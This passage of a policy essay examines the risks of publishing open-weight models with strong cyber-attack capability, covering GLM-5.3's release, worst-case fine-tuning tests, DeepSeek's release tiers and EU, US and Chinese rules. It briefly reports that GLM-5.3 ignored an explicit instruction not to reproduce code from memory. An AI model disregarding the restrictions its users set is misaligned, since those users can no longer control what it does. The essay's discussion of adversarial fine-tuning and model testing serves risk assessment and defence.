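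Z.ai could have done this work without publishing its weights, by searching the same projects with a private model, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. The defensive benefit specific to open weights comes from everyone else who can now run such searches on their own code, and nobody has counted them.

Fixing vulnerabilities may also take longer than finding them. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already receive, a stronger open-weight model mostly adds to their backlog, unless it also writes fixes they can trust.

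Defenders who connect such a model to their own systems also risk it ignoring their restrictions, which matters less to an attacker as long as the model breaks into the target. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to, according to Pogorelec. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model follows its restrictions before giving it wider access.

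### Why vulnerability counts can't settle the question

One way to look for an effect on real attacks is to track the number of software flaws publicly recorded each year and the share that attackers are known to exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of recorded flaws rises from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year while the exploited share stays at 1%.

In this example, the percentage stays steady only because the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. If defenders had found and fixed all 50,000 additional flaws before anyone could use them, the share would have fallen to 0.5%.

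A rise like that would be concerning, but it would not show that open models caused it. A vulnerability record describes the faulty software but usually does not identify the model that found the flaw, let alone one that an attacker used to exploit it. Closed models were finding flaws in large numbers months before GLM-5.3 came out. The count of recorded flaws rises when defenders search harder, even if attacks do not increase, and better detection can account for part of a rise in known exploitation. The figures also miss attacks that need no software flaw, such as those that begin with a stolen password.

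Comparing exploitation in the months before and after a model's release would not isolate the release's effect. GLM-5.3's weights appeared at the end of August, when companies were also releasing stronger closed models, attackers were learning to use the tools they already had, and defenders were publishing many more fixes for attackers to study. Each of these could increase exploitation in the autumn.

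The time between the publication of a fix for a flaw and the first known attack on it would be a more useful measure, because Epoch's study suggests that a capable open model could make the greatest difference there. A shorter interval soon after a major open release, especially for software whose fixes are public, would be stronger evidence than a rising total. Investigators would still need attackers' files or a host's records to tell whether the attackers had used an open model and whether anyone had trained it further.

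## How release decisions and rules deal with later modification

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before any evidence from real attacks exists, and it can't recall them afterward. On 6 September 2026, nine days after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, Z.ai's model card listed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The download figure isn't a count of users, because one person can download a model many times. The list of fine-tuned versions may also be incomplete, since anyone who trains the model for crime has no reason to list the result.

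UK AISI describes two partial remedies for a developer that regrets releasing a model. The developer can stop further downloads, which slows the model's spread, and can publish a safer replacement so that the harmful version becomes obsolete sooner. The replacement helps only if people prefer it, and an attacker has little reason to give up a model that works.

A simple calculation shows why testing before release matters more for open weights. Suppose that a model stays useful for T months, and that publishing it brings a net benefit of b a month if it is safe and a net harm of h a month if it isn't. A test delays the release by d months and has a chance q of revealing that the model is harmful, in which case the developer keeps it closed. The delay is worthwhile if

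qhT > (1 − q)bd.

The left side is the expected harm avoided, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting. If b and h are equal, the model stays useful for two years and the test takes half a month, testing an open model is worthwhile when q is above about 2%. For a closed model that the developer could withdraw within a month, after noticing the harm, the threshold would be about 33%. These figures are invented, but the threshold is lower for the open model because the developer can't withdraw it.

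The calculation assumes that a bad test result would stop the release. If the developer will release the model regardless of the result, the test itself does not prevent any harm, though the delay can still give defenders time to prepare.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated potential harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. A low score on a hacking test also describes only the released version.

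Testers should start a worst-case fine-tuning test by describing the attacker they are imitating, including the attacker's money, skills and access to training data. They should then establish how capable that attacker could make the model, how this compares with what the attacker could make from models already available, and how easily other people could repeat the work. They should also report whether the model was still improving when they stopped, because if it was, a more patient attacker could go further.

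Suppose the new model scores R at release and further training could add G, while the best existing open model scores B and the same effort could add H to that. The attacker's gain from the new release is

(R + G) − (B + H).

A test of the released version measures only R − B, the new model's score minus the old model's, before further training. If R is 40 and B is 45, the new model looks harmless, but if training then adds 20 points to the new model and five to the old one, an attacker can reach 60 instead of 50.

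Estimating H is expensive because the developer has to train its rivals' models as well as its own. OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss. Its biology tests compared a further-trained version of gpt-oss with rival open models that had not received that training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what people could make of the rivals. The error makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it does, so a finding that it added little is more reassuring. But a developer that used the same method might withhold a model that adds nothing.

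UK AISI wants outside auditors to have full access to the model before release, because auditors who can only query it can't assess what modification would do. Its researchers consider such audits and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. An auditor who trains a model to attack creates a dangerous model that someone has to guard. OpenAI kept the weights of its modified gpt-oss private and described its methods only in general terms.

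On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that requires testing before it releases a model's weights. DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its hosted service, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), every model DeepSeek plans to publish must first be tested without the service's external filters in four areas, including cyberattacks.

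Testing the model without filters is better than testing the hosted version, but removing a filter is different from training the model further. A test without filters measures R, and 刘 describes no step that would measure G. A model could therefore pass the test and still be a good starting point for someone who trains it on a few thousand hacking exercises.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer also has to decide what test result would stop a release. The limit can be marginal, which restricts how much a model may add to what people can already get, or absolute, which restricts how capable any published model may be, whatever else is available.

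The table gives an example with invented numbers. The marginal test allows a release to raise the best open score by up to five points, and the absolute test allows any score up to 50. The best open model starts at 40.

| Release | Best open score before | Best open score after | Marginal test | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 43 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 43 | 46 | Pass | Pass |
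| Third | 46 | 49 | Pass | Pass |
| Fourth | 49 | 52 | Pass | Fail |
| Fifth | 52 | 55 | Pass | Fail |

Each release adds three points and passes the marginal test. Together they add 15 points, three times the limit for a single release. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because if scores are accurate only to within four points, each developer can honestly report no clear improvement on the previous model.

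In OpenAI's own study, Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but they warned of this kind of build-up and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Developers could also keep the marginal test but measure from a fixed date. If no model may score more than five points above the best open model of 1 January, the second release in the example fails, because it scores six points above that model. This works only if all developers use the same starting point, and someone eventually has to decide when to move it.

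An absolute limit requires agreement on where serious danger begins. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, shows that companies draw this line in different ways. Amazon's threshold is help "beyond other publicly available research or tools" that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. This standard is marginal, so each new open model makes it harder to exceed. A model reaches one of Meta's thresholds if it can automate the compromise of a well-protected corporate network from beginning to end, regardless of what rivals have published.

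The Forum also notes that most companies' thresholds concern help for people with little skill and generally don't address highly skilled, well-funded attackers. Those attackers are the people best able to train an open-weight model further, and they could then pass the result to everyone else.

DeepSeek's policy combines marginal and absolute standards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each area of risk:

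| Tier | Model's level in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of how close the model comes to a "red line", measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis that shows a documented safety margin below the red line |

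The five releases in the toy example would probably all fall into L2, so each would face the red-line analysis. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek must also record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The policy therefore accounts for the gradual increase that worried OpenAI.

But the boundaries between the tiers move as other companies release models. A model that counts as L3 today could be L2 in a year without becoming less dangerous, because closed models will have improved. DeepSeek can publish an L1 model under standard procedures even if it would have counted as L3 before a rival released a stronger one. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a margin was wide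 enough to allow for later fine-tuning.

### If a rival will publish anyway

A common argument against withholding a model is that someone else will soon publish one just as capable. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recognise in *Beyond the Binary* that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish and another may release a similar one after very little evaluation.

Recent releases suggest how long one company might delay attackers by withholding a model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, and in November Moonshot AI published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is probably at least as good at hacking. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, attackers would have waited about two or three months for something similar. With T set to three months in the earlier calculation, a two-week test is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a harmful model is above about 14%,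 compared with 2% before. This weakens the case for caution but doesn't eliminate it, and three months is still several times longer than the delay Z.ai chose.

The argument holds only if rivals would have progressed just as fast without the release. Other teams learn from published models, as CyberFactory did when it trained its model on examples from GLM-5.2, so withholding a model could also slow later ones. Under rules like DeepSeek's, a release also makes it easier for a competitor to publish. If every company decides that holding back is pointless, all of them will publish, including any that would have preferred a general agreement to wait. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose common standards that tie how openly a model is released to its demonstrated safety.

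### What Z.ai's two-week delay could achieve

ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called GLM-5.3 the first case they knew of in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights, but paying customers could already use the model through its hosted service. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. For two weeks, defenders could use those functions while Z.ai could still see and stop misuse. Once the weights were released, anyone could run the model without being a selected partner or verified user.

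Two weeks is enough time to run more tests, train the model to refuse more requests and let some partners fix urgent flaws, but it is short compared with the work defenders face. Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws, and Axios reports that more than 1,000 were of high or critical severity. If none had been fixed when Z.ai announced the model, maintainers would have needed to fix about 174 a day to finish before the release.

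The two-week delay also added little to the time defenders already had, since AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about ten times as long.

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, concludes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights achieved. They would need Z.ai's results from before and after the delay, including tests of how well the added safeguards survived further training. It would also help to know whether any result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing and then kept to it, which suggests it was mainly preparing for a release it had already decided on.

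Z.ai's licence also requires any company that sells access to the model and earns more than $10 billion a year, counting its affiliates, to pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially. This could lead the largest hosts to add better monitoring. Smaller hosts and private users don't need a review, and the licence expressly permits fine-tuning. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, a day earlier under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition.

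A licence also does little to stop people who are willing to break the law. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting requirement with Z.ai's temporary one. Both approaches give defenders early access, but OpenAI and Anthropic can still suspend a customer, tighten a filter or withdraw the model a year later. They can also extend access gradually and stop if they see misuse, whereas Z.ai expanded access from selected partners to everyone in one step.

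Vetted access also limits modification, because customers can train the model further only if the company offers that option. A criminal might pass the checks with a false identity or steal an approved customer's account, but the company can then search its records and cut off access.

Vetting can shut out defenders whom the company doesn't know, but a developer can combine it with a later open release. UK AISI recommends releasing a model in stages and watching how people use it at each stage before publishing the weights. Z.ai's two-week stage was a short version of this. A longer stage would reveal more about ordinary misuse, but a developer would still need a worst-case fine-tuning test to learn what someone could do by changing the model's parameters, because users of a hosted model can't change them.

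### Whom the rules reach

Company policies are voluntary, and 刘 doubts that developers will keep following them when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A law could apply to the developer that publishes a model, the host that stores copies or runs them for customers, the modifier who trains the model further, or the user. The table shows how far the main rules and proposals applied to each in early December 2026.

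| Rule or proposal | Developer | Host | Modifier | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes, with extra duties for the most capable models | Not for hosting alone | Only after a very large modification | No |
| Recommendations of two US House committee chairs | Indirectly, through lost customers | Indirectly, through lost customers | Indirectly, through lost customers | Yes, for federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure |
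| China's draft export controls | Yes, when exporting a listed technology | Yes, when deploying a restricted model abroad | Probably only when exporting from China | No |

None of these would directly stop a criminal who modifies a downloaded model. Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, whichever model the intruder uses, but the police can't enforce the law against an intruder they haven't found.

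#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market, even if the developer is based elsewhere. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open licence is exempt from some documentation duties. It loses this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act does not name worst-case fine-tuning tests, but a developer could use them to meet these duties.

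The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor open models after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it therefore encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers give developers a reason to test models before releasing them, but they are less useful once people have downloaded the weights.

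A company that modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, but only for its own changes. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 suggest this should happen when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. CyberFactory, the largest academic effort to train a hacking model, used 256 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, they would need to run for more than a year to reach the threshold. The rule would therefore not cover almost any of the specialised hacking models that universities and independent teams have made. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but also thousands of harmless projects such as legal assistants and translation tools.

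#### The United States

According to Özcan and colleagues, the United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models in mid-2025. A year later, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate these models as they caught up with closed ones.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and also building up American open models.

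These recommendations address American dependence on Chinese technology more than the spread of hacking ability. The ban wouldn't affect criminals, because they don't bid for federal contracts. A company that adapts a Chinese model might lose customers, but only if the ban also covers modified versions. Attackers could download and retrain a capable American open model as easily as a Chinese one, unless its developer had tested it and withheld the most dangerous versions.

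Other American proposals focus on the developer. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). For an open-weight model, the government would have to win that case before the weights were published. Risk that builds up through later fine-tuning, or over several small releases, may never look imminent while a court could still prevent it.

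#### China

Chinese policy supports both open models and state control over them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Also in July, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models, while Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

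On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

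Because public technology is exempt, the government can best intervene before a model's first release. Simplified licensing could serve as a safety check if officials asked for the results of a worst-case fine-tuning test. If they only record the export, the developer will still decide alone whether the model is safe to publish.
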